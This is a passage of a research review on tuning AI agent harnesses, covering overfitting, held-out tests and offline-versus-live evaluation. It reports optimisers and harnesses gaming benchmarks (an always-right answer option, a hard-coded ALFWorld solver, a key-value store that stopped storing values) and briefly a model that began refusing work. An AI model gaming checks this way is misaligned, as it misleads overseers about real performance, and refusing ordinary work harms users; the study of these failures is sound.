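The second version matters less for a support agent, since no unit test can pick the right refund out of five. The comparison also leaves out that a team tunes a harness once and can then use it on thousands of tickets, while sampling takes five runs for every new task. Equal-budget sampling is therefore a better check on where a measured gain came from than on which method uses less compute in the long run. Here the tuned harness did no better on new tasks, so reusing it would save nothing.

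Wang and colleagues also tried rewriting the harness separately for each task. Most edits fitted the harness to the task by recording a specific fix. For a task about counting the tokens in a data set, for example, the rewritten prompt specified which columns to read and which tokeniser setting to use. Such fixes often saved time on tasks the agent could already solve but rarely helped with the hardest ones.

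### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues made their estimates of overfitting and extra computation by tuning harnesses for 11 models on four benchmarks, in 25 combinations, with Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt. Let S(H) be the score of harness H on the tuning set. Their method compares four harnesses:

- H₀, the original;
- H₀⁺, the original with as much computation per task as the tuned harness uses;
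- H₁, the tuned harness;
- H₁⁻, the tuned harness with its shortcuts switched off.

The three parts of the gain are

extra computation: T = S(H₀⁺) − S(H₀)

overfitting: O = S(H₁) − S(H₁⁻)

remainder: G = S(H₁⁻) − S(H₀⁺)

and they add up to the measured gain, S(H₁) − S(H₀).

An AI agent carries out most of this procedure, and a person reviews its two main decisions. The first is how to match the tuned harness's computation. For example, if the tuned harness calls the model ten times per task, H₀⁺ might run the original harness ten times and take a majority vote. The second is which parts of the tuned harness count as shortcuts, meaning they exploit a pattern specific to the benchmark. The agent then makes the smallest change that disables each shortcut.

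Tuning a small model's harness on 48 SWE-bench tasks let the model solve 13 more of them, a gain of 27.1 points. The new harness warned the agent whenever a fix added at least 12 lines or deleted at least eight, because successful fixes in the tuning set were usually short. Without this warning, the agent solved three fewer tasks. The new harness also called the model 44% more often, and the original harness solved three more tasks when given a matching budget. The remaining seven tasks came from changes that should help with any programming task, such as telling the agent when an edit command had left the file unchanged.

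The average shares of 54% for overfitting and 14% for extra computation, over the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain, hide large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
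| CREATE (finding many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% is so high largely because 13 of the 21 gains come from ALFWorld and LiveMath. It would have been much lower with more programming tasks, so it is not a reliable estimate for other agents.

On CREATE, which rewards a large pool of good answers, one tuned harness called the model 20 times per question. For one model, the original harness did better than the tuned one when given an equal budget. SkillOpt can edit only a document of instructions, so it couldn't add model calls, and it produced no significant gain on CREATE. It still overfit on LiveMath, where shortcuts accounted for 88% of its gain.

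The remainder on SWE-bench is only an upper limit on real improvement. In two of the five combinations, the method found no shortcuts or extra computation, yet the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Those two had gained only four and six tasks out of 48, so lucky selection is a likely explanation.

### A controller that never called its model

ALFWorld is a simulator in which an agent reads descriptions of a house and does chores such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. Ding and colleagues used Meta-Harness to tune an agent for it on 50 games, starting with a very small model that failed every one. The tuned harness won all 50 without calling the model. It had grown from 66 lines of code to 503, including a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and a fixed recipe for each chore, such as taking an object to the fridge to cool it.

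This program also won 93.3% of the held-out games. The researchers had deliberately left three types of chore and one type of room out of the tuning set, but the program could handle those too. They suspect that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, already knew the simulator from its training data and wrote that knowledge into the code. Anyone who looked only at the held-out score would have concluded that tuning had made the agent much better at household tasks in general.

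Whether this counts as overfitting depends on what the agent is for. The resulting program is excellent and nearly free to run for someone who only needs to win ALFWorld games, but it is no help to someone who wants the small model to handle an unfamiliar house. A support team would face the same question about its own rules. The company's 30-day refund limit belongs in the harness because it applies to every ticket. A rule that approves any refund request with a photo might score just as well on the old tickets, but only because the customers who sent photos happened to have valid claims.

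The LiveMath shortcut also worked on held-out questions. The answer option that was always right in the tuning set appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was right in all of them. A tuned harness for the smallest model answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall score of 60% therefore mostly reflects how the questions were written.

Held-out cases from the same source shared the quirk and so could not reveal it, as with the logic puzzles whose answer was rarely "unknown". They still catch a lot of ordinary overfitting. Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the measured gain in 13 of 15 combinations, and less than half as large in eight. In four of the 15, the tuned harness did worse than the original.

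### Choosing by validation score

Ding and colleagues also measured how much it helps to choose the final version by its validation score. For each of 16 combinations tuned with Meta-Harness, they took the harness with the best tuning score and the one with the best validation score, and ran both on the held-out tasks. During tuning, the proposer received each version's total validation score but no validation cases or transcripts.

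The version chosen by validation score did better on held-out tasks than the version with the highest tuning score in 10 of the 16 combinations, and worse in the other six. On average, it scored 8.5 points higher on SWE-bench, 8.0 higher on ALFWorld and 0.8 higher on LiveMath, but slightly lower on CREATE. In 14 of the 16 combinations, its held-out gain was smaller than the other version's gain on the tuning set, but that is a demanding comparison because luck inflates the highest tuning score.

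The validation sets help explain the differences between benchmarks. The ALFWorld validation games included chores that were missing from the tuning set, so they could reveal when a harness handled only the chores it was tuned on. The 18 LiveMath validation questions had the same always-right option as the tuning questions, so choosing by validation score rewarded the shortcut. The SWE-bench result is encouraging for small teams because the validation set had only 24 tasks, but a set that small will sometimes lead them to choose the wrong version.

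### Rules against narrow edits

Another approach is to block narrow edits before scoring them. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built HarnessCompass, a system whose main rule bans any edit that names a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair. Before writing an edit, the proposer must assess whether the change would still help with an unseen software library. They tuned the system on 50 SWE-bench tasks and held out the other 450, which makes this one of the clearest measurements of transfer.

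HarnessCompass has two other components. After each failure, the system asks the agent how the harness hindered it, and keeps only the problems that the transcript supports. It also tunes the executable parts and the written guidance separately, then merges the useful edits from both and removes duplicates. The table shows results as these components are added one at a time, along with AHE's results on the same split.

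| Harness | 50 tuning tasks | 450 held-out tasks | Measured gain | Held-out gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 51.6% | | | |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% | 9.0 | 3.1 | 0.34 |
| Ban on narrow edits | 62.0% | 58.4% | 8.0 | 6.8 | 0.85 |
| Ban and agent feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% | 12.0 | 4.2 | 0.35 |
| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.73 |

AHE and the version with only the ban differ by one point (half a task) on the tuning set, but by nearly 4 points on the held-out tasks. Adding the agent's feedback raised the tuning score by 4 points and lowered the held-out score by 2.6, even though the ban still applied. A team that looked only at its 50 tuning tasks would have seen that change as an improvement.

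If two harnesses disagree on a fifth of tasks, the difference between their scores on 450 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2 points. HarnessCompass's 5.7-point lead over AHE is therefore probably real, while the 2.6-point drop is less certain. The harness also raised the score of a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 70.2% to 73.6% on the held-out tasks. Unlike AHE's gains on other models, this gain was measured on tasks that were not used in the tuning.

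*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search in more ways. The name stands for regularized recursive self-improvement, and regularization in machine learning means penalising complexity so that a model fits less noise. The system limits how many changes the proposer can bundle into one version, and lowers the limit as the run goes on. A second model rejects edits that contain task names or answers before scoring. The researchers also run the original harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varies by chance. The system then rejects any version that scores below the best so far by more than that amount, requires a larger gain from versions that use more tokens, and marks parts for removal when they have stopped helping.

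They tuned on 120 legal tasks from a benchmark called Harvey LAB and held out 40 more. They then ran the harnesses on three other benchmarks of professional work with different kinds of tasks. The table shows the change in score from the original harness, in points.

| Method | Tuning tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
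| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

All five methods performed similarly on the held-out legal tasks, so a developer with only those 40 tasks would have had no reason to prefer one. On the other benchmarks, RRSI did much better than the rest, despite having the smallest measured gain. When the researchers removed all the restrictions, the gain on the tuning tasks tripled to 3.4 points, but the gain on the other benchmarks fell to 0.6.

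RRSI's harness used 55% more tokens per task than the original, and Xia and colleagues did not give the original an equal budget, so extra computation may account for part of RRSI's gain. It can't explain why RRSI gained more than unrestricted tuning, which used even more tokens.

The developers of the winning system ran each comparison, and AHE might have done better if its own developers had run it. But the two groups worked independently on different tasks, and both found that blocking narrow edits improved transfer more than it improved the tuning score.

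### When harness gains carry over

None of these studies varied only the type of task, so the conditions for transfer have to be inferred by comparing benchmarks. Whether a benchmark has exploitable patterns seems to matter most. LiveMath has an answer option that is always right, and ALFWorld has a small, fixed set of objects and chores. The bugs in SWE-bench come from real projects and need different fixes, so no single answer could be built into a harness.

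Rich tasks also give the proposer more information to use. Wang and colleagues had agents rewrite their own harnesses while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The score measures how efficiently an agent completes the levels compared with people. With the same limit on actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. The gains were smaller on five longer strategy and simulation games, where Claude Opus 4.8 improved by 6.4 points and GPT-5.4 by 3.9.

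In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. When it could write only notes, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it made one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished the game in 256 actions. Each harness had to work only in the game it was developed in, so these results show that an agent can adapt its tools to a task with detailed feedback, but not that the tools would help in another game.

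In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let nine models improve a minimal harness using 160 visible tasks, then scored the results on 448 held-out tasks. All nine raised the held-out score, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised it from 29.7 to 46.3. A combination of harnesses built by people scored 47.5.

These gains are probably larger than a typical team would see. Huang and colleagues chose tasks on which better harnesses had already made a difference, and the original harness had only a command line and a way to submit answers. They ran each experiment once. The visible and held-out tasks come from the same five benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's harness contains separate procedures for two of them. Some of the gain might therefore disappear on office work from another source.

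The gains were largest where the original harness lacked something important. On questions that need web research, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools for searching and reading web pages, and the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. On office tasks, where even the human-built harness beat the original by only 5.5 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained 3.2. The SWE-bench results fit this pattern. HarnessCompass started from 51.6% on its held-out tasks and gained 8.8 points, while AHE's harness started from 75.2% and gained 0.4, though it had been tuned on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench.

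The room for improvement depends on the model as well as the task. The office results above are for agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Huang and colleagues repeated the tuning for a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the same tasks rose from 14.2 to 34.0.

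## From held-out cases to deployed agents

A held-out set made from old support tickets shows how an agent would do on more tickets of the same kind, with the same model, tools and grader. After deployment, customers may ask for different things or want something the grader doesn't measure, and the supplier may replace the model. Any of these can shrink a gain that was real on the held-out cases, and some can make it larger.

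*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) sorts these problems into two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what the people responsible for a system want and what they have written down. The model gap is the difference between the real world and the picture of it built into the tests ("model" here doesn't mean a language model). In one example, an optimiser had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names. The optimiser reported about six times the original throughput, but its version of the store had stopped storing the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them on request. This was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever clients give it, and also a model gap, because real values are not predictable.

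A held-out set from the same benchmark would not have caught this. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in a changing world no test before deployment can prove that either gap is closed. Their argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show how often the gaps spoil a measured gain. Finding that out requires comparing scores from before release with what happened afterwards.

### Offline scores and live results

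Only a few comparisons of this kind have been published for agents and assistants, mostly by companies describing their own systems. They compare offline scores, from tests run before release, with live results, usually from A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions.

The most detailed study, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), comes from Meta. It compared 489 pairs of versions of a conversational assistant across 27 experiments. Some versions differed in their model and others only in their system prompt. Offline, each version answered the same 4,832 prompts, and a classifier estimated how likely each answer was to bring the user back within six hours. The live measure was user engagement over seven days.

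The strictest test used 113 pairs from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed their method, so it also tests the method on a later period. Live engagement differed significantly in 68 of the pairs, and the classifier predicted a difference in 72. Of those 72, it was right about 24 and got the direction wrong in 31. In the other 17, live engagement did not differ significantly.

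All 31 reversals came from pairs in which one version used a model from a more capable class. The other 78 pairs are more like harness tuning, because both models were in the same class. Among these pairs, the classifier predicted 40 differences, and the live tests confirmed 23 and reversed none. The remaining 17 may include real effects too small for the live tests to detect.

The researchers also built a combined score that accounted for the model's class, with weights learned from earlier experiments. Of its 75 predictions, 58 were right and none were reversed. Nearly all of the improvement came from pairs of models from different classes. On same-class pairs, it was right 25 times out of 42, hardly better than the classifier alone. A company without Meta's record of past live tests could not have made this correction. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of task success, since a user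 may come back because the first answer was wrong.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) reports a strong correlation between offline scores and live results at the bank Nubank. In an A/B test of the agent that handles card deliveries, customer satisfaction was 37 points higher than with earlier versions, and the share of requests resolved without a human agent was 29 points higher. However, if a team keeps improving an agent, its offline and live scores will both rise from version to version, producing a strong correlation even if the offline score can't be used to tell whether a particular edit helped. Nubank also releases only versions that pass its offline tests, so it can't know how the rejected ones would have done.

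*A/B Agent* (2026) measures the same relationship for an agent that proposes changes to recommendation systems. A model judge's overall scores for the proposals correlated at 0.67 with the results of live A/B tests. The scores therefore explained a little under half of the variation in live results, so they are useful for deciding which proposals to test first but can't replace the tests.

At the delivery company Meituan, the pass rate on simulated cases was a poor guide to live satisfaction. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to replace GPT-5.4 in a food-delivery support agent with a cheaper in-house model. The first version, trained on records of past conversations, passed 93.0% of simulated cases, but live satisfaction was 4.6 points lower than with GPT-5.4. Retraining the model five times on failures from its own live conversations raised its simulated pass rate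 by only 1.1 points, to 94.1%, but raised live satisfaction by 6.3 points, to slightly above GPT-5.4's. The retrained model still passed fewer simulated cases than GPT-5.4, so a team that chose by pass rate would have kept the more expensive model.

A second offline measure detected signs of the problem that the pass rate had missed in the simulated conversations. Another language model inspected these conversations for mistakes and found them in 6.42% of the first version's conversations, 1.97% of the last version's and 4.60% of GPT-5.4's. Meituan was changing the model's weights, not its harness, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about prompt tuning, but a prompt team that relies on a simulated pass rate could be misled in the same way.

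### A different mix of requests

Suppose the support company from the earlier example has enough held-out tickets to measure its agent reliably on three kinds of request. Most of its test cases are about refunds, but half of its live requests are now about account changes, such as a new address.

| Kind of request | Share of test cases | Share of live requests | Original agent | Tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
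| Refunds | 60% | 20% | 60% | 85% |
| Late parcels | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Account changes | 10% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Overall, test mix | | | 65% | 78% |
| Overall, live mix | | | 73% | 68% |

The tuned agent looks up an order before doing anything else. This raises the pass rate on refunds by 25 points but lowers it on account changes by 20, because it confuses customers who want to change their address and have no order. The pass rate on other requests doesn't change. The overall change therefore depends on the share of each kind of request. Refunds make up 60% of the test set and account changes 10%, so the pass rate rises by 0.6 × 25 − 0.1 × 20 = 13 points. In live use the shares are 20% and 50%, so the change is 0.2 × 25 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 points. If 80% of live requests were about refunds and 10% about account changes, the gain would be 18 points, more than the test showed.

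None of this is due to overfitting or luck, since the pass rates for each kind of request are correct. But with only 40 cases, the company would probably not notice the problem. Only four of them would be about account changes, and a 20-point fall in the pass rate on those four would add less than one failure on average. A set built from past failures, as Anthropic advises, is especially likely to differ from live traffic in its mix of requests, because it leaves out those the agent already handled well.

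The agent can also change the mix of requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine emails. For difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and users who get an excellent draft trust the model with a difficult email next. Out of 100 users who start with a routine email, 90 make a second request. Of those requests, 10 are difficult with the old model and 80 with the new one. The success rate on second requests is 83.3% for the old model and 72.2% for the new one. The old model would therefore look better in an A/B test, although the new one is at least as good at both kinds of email.

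Li splits the live difference into two parts:

live difference = difference on the old model's mix + effect of the changed mix

In the example this is 4.4 − 15.6 = −11.1 points, allowing for rounding. Li also proves that offline and live comparisons must favour the same model if the difference on the old mix is at least as large as the product of the share of requests that change kind and the gap between the new model's best and worst success rates. Here that product is 78% × 20 points, or 15.6 points, which is much more than 4.4, so agreement is not guaranteed.

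A live result can also be misleading. If the support agent got better at refunds and customers started bringing it harder disputes, its overall success rate could fall even though the service had improved. Comparing success rates within each category of request would show the improvement, provided the categories are narrow enough to separate easy disputes from hard ones.

### New customers

An agent tuned for one client may do worse for the next. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed sells an agent that uses different tools and localised dialogue for each client. The team found that no standard benchmark would fit every client, so it relies on A/B tests and client feedback. Another team adjusts its agent by hand for each client.

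Suppose the support company sells its agent to a second retailer. The rule about looking up the order first would probably still help with refunds, but a rule to refuse refunds after 30 days would be wrong if the second retailer allows 60.

To find out how well its edits carry over to other retailers, the company needs tickets from several retailers, including at least one whose tickets it did not use for tuning. More tickets from the first retailer are not enough. If an edit's true gain varies between retailers with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between the gains at two retailers has a standard deviation of about 11 points (8 × √2), even if the company measures the first retailer's gain perfectly.

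### Changed tools and policies

Meituan's support procedures can change while a version of the agent is in use, so an action that was right last month may now be wrong. Jiang and colleagues put the current procedure in the agent's input instead of relying on the model to remember it. When they train on past failures, they judge each one by the procedure that applied at the time. They include failures from several versions of the procedures so that the model learns to follow whichever one it receives. Before testing a new version of the agent, they rebuild the simulated test from the latest procedures.

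Rebuilding the test set matters because outdated cases can penalise correct behaviour. If the support company shortened its refund limit from 30 days to 14, a refund on day 20 would still be labelled correct in its old tickets. An agent that followed the new policy would fail those cases, and an engineer tuning on them might restore the old behaviour. Held-out tickets from the same period would have the same outdated labels, so scores on them would also make the change look like an improvement.

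Tools can also differ between testing and deployment. Krentsel and colleagues mention tests that replace an outside service with a stand-in without its rate limits. An agent that calls the service 20 times per ticket could do well with the stand-in but fail when the real service rejects its calls. At Nubank, an agent that explains the bank's products raised customer satisfaction, but the share of customer requests it resolved without a human agent fell slightly. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to temporary failures in calls to the language model.

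Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe similar problems at Cursor, which makes a coding agent. They say many faults in the harness only show up at scale. A failed tool call can also make the agent's later decisions worse, because the error stays in its context (the text the model works from). A few dozen cases are unlikely to include many rare tool failures, so an agent tuned on them may never have had to recover from one.

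### Model updates

When developers rent a model from a supplier, the supplier may change it. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) described this problem in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, when few companies had deployed agents. Suppliers often updated models silently and withdrew old ones. In a case study on detecting toxic comments, Ma and colleagues showed that an update could make an existing prompt perform worse and change which prompt design was best. They called for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check that a change has not broken anything. They warned that the methods used for ordinary software would need adapting, because a model's output varies between runs and can be affected by small changes in wording.

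The problem persisted in 2025. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran old models alongside new ones because upgrading broke parts of its agent. The team's prompts and tests had come to depend on how a particular model behaved.

Heule and Katz explain how this dependence arises. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list the lines to change, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. Each model can use the other format but makes more mistakes with it, so Cursor gives each model the format it was trained on. Cursor also writes different prompts for different versions of a model, and it spends weeks adapting the harness when it gets early access to a new one. One model began refusing work as its context filled up, and Cursor reduced the problem by changing the prompt, but a fix like that may not help the next model.

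A model upgrade can also make an old fix unnecessary. In 2024 Cursor's harness limited the number of tools the agent could call in one turn and showed it any code errors after every edit. Cursor has since removed most of these guardrails because newer models manage without them. So the gain from adding such a guardrail would have disappeared even if nobody had overfitted.

Even the position of an instruction can matter. *Tuning the harness, not the model* (Hollon and Tangedipalli, 2026) describes how LangChain, which makes software for building agents, adapted a harness to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The model often read the first page of a file and assumed it had seen the whole file. A warning in the file-reading tool's description had no effect, but the same words worked when the tool returned them with the page. Hollon and Tangedipalli recommend separating changes that should help any agent,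 such as this warning, from settings that suit one model.

Some gains from tuning a harness carry over to a new model, but they may be smaller. HarnessCompass's gain on held-out tasks was less than half as large with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with the original model, though Claude started from a much higher score. After a model upgrade, a team should rerun both the untuned and tuned harnesses to tell whether the old edits still help or the new model is simply better.

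### Simulated users

A support agent has to hold a conversation, so an offline test needs someone to play the customer. Many developers use a language model, which may behave differently from a real customer. The model might give the order number when asked, whereas a real customer might send a photo of the parcel and then stop replying.

Li cites several studies that found simulated users can behave quite differently from people, depending on the task. Small differences can also grow during a conversation, because each reply affects the next.

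Li and colleagues at Meta used a model to continue conversations from their test set and checked how well the resulting scores agreed with live A/B tests. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of live effects that were predicted. On 130 pairs of versions, agreement was 68% with no simulated replies, 82% with three and 76% with eight. This fits the idea that a few replies expose new faults, while a long exchange drifts from what people would do. However, on a broader set of 218 pairs, three simulated replies improved agreement by only 6.6 points, with an uncertainty range from −6.7 to 23.7.

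Jiang and colleagues say that some rare failures of Meituan's support agent appear only after deployment, when the model faces situations that its own behaviour has created. If a new model words its questions differently from the old one, customers will answer differently, and the old conversations contain no examples of those answers. Tuning against a simulated customer can also fit the agent to how the simulator responds, which held-out conversations with the same simulator would not reveal.

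### Graders that miss what users need

An agent can pass new cases without producing what its users want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked current project maintainers to review patches that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All of these patches had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the maintainers, who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, would have rejected many of them. To account for the reviewers' inconsistency, METR also had them review the human-written patches that had originally fixed the bugs.

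A rise in a coding agent's pass rate is worth less to a company if its engineers still have to rewrite the patches. The gain could also be larger than it looks if tuning made the code easier to maintain, because the tests don't measure maintainability.

Customer support has a similar problem even with live measurements. Gupta and colleagues point out that a support team can raise its AI agent's satisfaction score by transferring difficult or annoyed customers to human agents, leaving the AI agent only the easy cases. For this reason, Nubank also tracks the share of requests resolved without a human agent. If it tracked only that share, an AI agent could score well by never letting a customer reach a person.

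Some requirements only become clear after something goes wrong. Krentsel and colleagues imagine a company that doesn't realise it wants human approval for large refunds until its agent issues one of more than a thousand dollars. Before that, the company's tests would count such refunds as successes.

### How teams check deployed agents

The survey by Pan and colleagues shows how developers were dealing with these problems in 2025. They received 306 responses between July and October and based their main results on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 respondents described how they evaluated their agents. Of those, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used a model judge and 42% used fixed rules, and many combined these methods. With so few answers, the 74% figure has a margin of error of about 15 points. The researchers also recruited partly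 through their own networks and events, so the sample may not be typical of developers.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, all that used a model judge also used human reviewers. In some cases, experts reviewed the answers the judge was least confident about, plus a random sample of the rest. Human review can reveal faults that a test set misses, but some feedback takes a long time to arrive. One team's agent helps clinics get approval from insurers, and the team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money.

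Most of the deployed agents also had limited freedom to cause harm. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half served the company's own employees. A person who checks each result can stop an error that the tests didn't predict. Such checks make it safer to deploy an agent with a doubtful test score, but they also make the success of these deployments weak evidence of how the agents would do without supervision.

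Companies with many users can run live experiments. Cursor tests harness changes on its own benchmark and then in A/B tests. It measures how much of the agent's code remains in the user's codebase after fixed periods. It also has a language model check the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to another feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. In one live experiment, Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising the agent's context, but dropped the idea because the improvement was negligible.

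In *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, O'Keefe and Volkov describe a fuller sequence of checks for a system that decides which model should handle each request. They tuned its settings by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest. They then tested the chosen settings on a held-out set and finally on live traffic. The live test captured costs that are hard to model in advance, such as those of switching models mid-conversation. They report good live results but don't state the held-out results, so readers can't tell how well the held-out test predicted live performance. OpenAI describes a similar process at its customer Intercom, which tests new models on transcripts of real support conversations before running A/B tests.

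### Company reports of tuning gains

Companies that publish their results rarely give scores for both the tuning cases and the held-out ones. *Better Harness* (Trivedy) gives both for a LangChain experiment in which an AI agent revised a harness using five tuning cases. Some cases tested whether the agent running in the harness chose and used its tools correctly, and others tested whether it asked sensible follow-up questions. The table shows how many cases passed before and after tuning.

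| Model and kind of case | Tuning cases | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, tools | 1 → 2 of 2 | 7 → 7 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, follow-up questions | 0 → 2 of 3 | 2 → 6 of 6 |
| GLM-5, tools | 0 → 2 of 2 | 6 → 7 of 8 |
| GLM-5, follow-up questions | 0 → 3 of 3 | 1 → 6 of 6 |

In total, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 60 points on the tuning cases and 29 on the held-out ones, a transfer ratio of 0.48. GLM-5 gained 100 and 43 points, a ratio of 0.43. But follow-up questions made up 60% of the tuning cases and 43% of the held-out ones, and the models already passed most of the held-out tool cases. Reweighting the held-out results to match the tuning set's mix of cases raises the ratios to 0.67 and 0.55.

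The improvement on follow-up questions is impressive, since both models went from failing most of the held-out cases to passing all six. Some of the new instructions were very general, such as not to ask for details the user had already given. The weak point is the small tuning set. One case is worth 20 points, so the exact ratios mean little. Trivedy also says the held-out cases cover the same capabilities as the tuning cases, so they don't test whether the improvement would hold if users asked for different things.

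Hollon and Tangedipalli report that tuning raised Nemotron 3 Ultra's typical score on LangChain's own tests from about 0.80 to 0.84. They kept a change only if it improved results in repeated runs and broke nothing else, and they rejected one helpful change because it relied on a phrase from a single test case. These steps reduce the influence of luck and remove obvious shortcuts, but the article gives no held-out score, so readers can't tell how much of the 4-point gain would remain on new cases. The article also compares the model's best run, 0.86, with the best run of Claude Opus 4.8, 0.87. The typical scores are 0.84 and 0.86, so comparing best runs makes the difference look smaller.

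Reports like these show that tuning can help, but they can't show how often it does, because companies choose which results to publish. Suppose 100 companies tune their agents and none of the changes has any effect on live users. If each company runs one A/B test with a standard error of 2 points, two or three of them will see a statistically significant improvement of about 4 points or more by luck. If only those companies publish their results, every report will describe a success.

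Many of the companies also have something to sell. LangChain sells software for testing agents, and the article about Intercom promotes OpenAI's models. These companies have little reason to publish a failure, though that doesn't make their results false. Their accounts of ideas that didn't work, such as Cursor's expensive summariser, are therefore valuable. Hollon and Tangedipalli say that most of the changes they tried for Nemotron did not survive testing.

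## Keeping a small test set informative during development

The support company's 40 tickets lost much of their value as a test because the engineers read every failure and wrote edits to fix it. With its next set, the company can hide some of the tickets from the engineers, but it has to decide which ones to hide, how many, and how much to reveal each time it tests on them.

### Splitting by customer, topic or date

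A random split works well if the cases are unrelated, but support tickets often aren't. One customer may write five times about the same lost parcel. If three of those tickets land in the tuning set and two in the held-out set, an edit written for that parcel will help in both, and the held-out score will overstate how well the agent handles other customers. The company can prevent this by keeping all of a customer's tickets in the same set. When cases share facts, splitting by topic prevents the same problem, as in the research-agent experiment, where all the questions about one article stayed together.

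The best way to choose a held-out set depends on what will be new in deployment. A company that plans to sell its support agent to new retailers should hold out all of one retailer's tickets. If it will keep serving the same retailers, it should hold out the most recent tickets, because the deployed agent will handle tickets that arrive after the ones used to tune it.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026), which measures automatic harness tuning, uses three separate sets in each run: repair cases for fixing the harness, gate cases for deciding whether to accept a fix, and scorecard cases for reporting results. For each domain of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 74 of the 114 tasks go to the scorecard, which leaves at most 40 for the other two sets. Each run draws its own split, so a repair task in one run may be a scorecard task in another. This is fine for a program that keeps no memory between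 runs, but an engineer who read the repair tasks in every run would eventually see much of the benchmark.

A team needs the third set because the score used to choose a version tends to be too high. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final version's test score was below the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs. If the validation scores were unbiased and the two sets equally hard, one would expect this in about half the runs, or 81. *HarnessOpt-Bench* notes that the test tasks may also have been harder.

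### Who may see held-out failures

The safest rule is that whoever edits the agent sees only the pass rate on held-out cases, never the transcripts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic prompt-tuning system built this way, which ran on ten in-house sets of 9 to 100 cases, mostly legal documents. One component runs the tests and keeps the results. The models that diagnose failures, draft edits and review the drafts receive only tuning cases. The system warns of overfitting when the tuning score rises and the held-out score doesn't.

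Many of the held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so this warning is crude. Wahi calls a score on so few cases "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement". Suppose an edit fixes 10% of tickets. The chance that a held-out set of six contains none of those tickets is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so this good edit would set off the warning about half the time.

A held-out case that prompts an edit becomes a tuning case, but sometimes the team should accept this. If a held-out ticket shows the agent sending a refund to the wrong account, the engineers should fix the fault at once, move the ticket to the tuning set and replace it in the held-out set.

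Under an early set of guidelines, written in 2024 for people who test models for dangerous capabilities, evaluators improve the agent on development tasks and then score it on separate test tasks. During scoring, they may still fix a crash, a broken tool or a faulty grader, but not a real weakness such as bad reasoning. Some fixes help on one kind of task and hurt on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of time. Evaluators may apply such a fix to the test tasks only if they decided to do so during development.

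The guidelines also treat a development score well above the test score as a warning sign, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. They suggest testing a less heavily tuned version to see whether the tuning did harm. They describe all this advice as informed guesswork that nobody had yet tried in a full evaluation.

Those evaluators wanted to avoid underestimating a model, so they could be generous about repairs. A team that wants to know how reliable its agent is should be stricter. It should apply every repair to both the old and new versions, and look for grading mistakes among the passes as well as the failures, because correcting the failures alone can only raise the score.

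### How many cases a comparison needs

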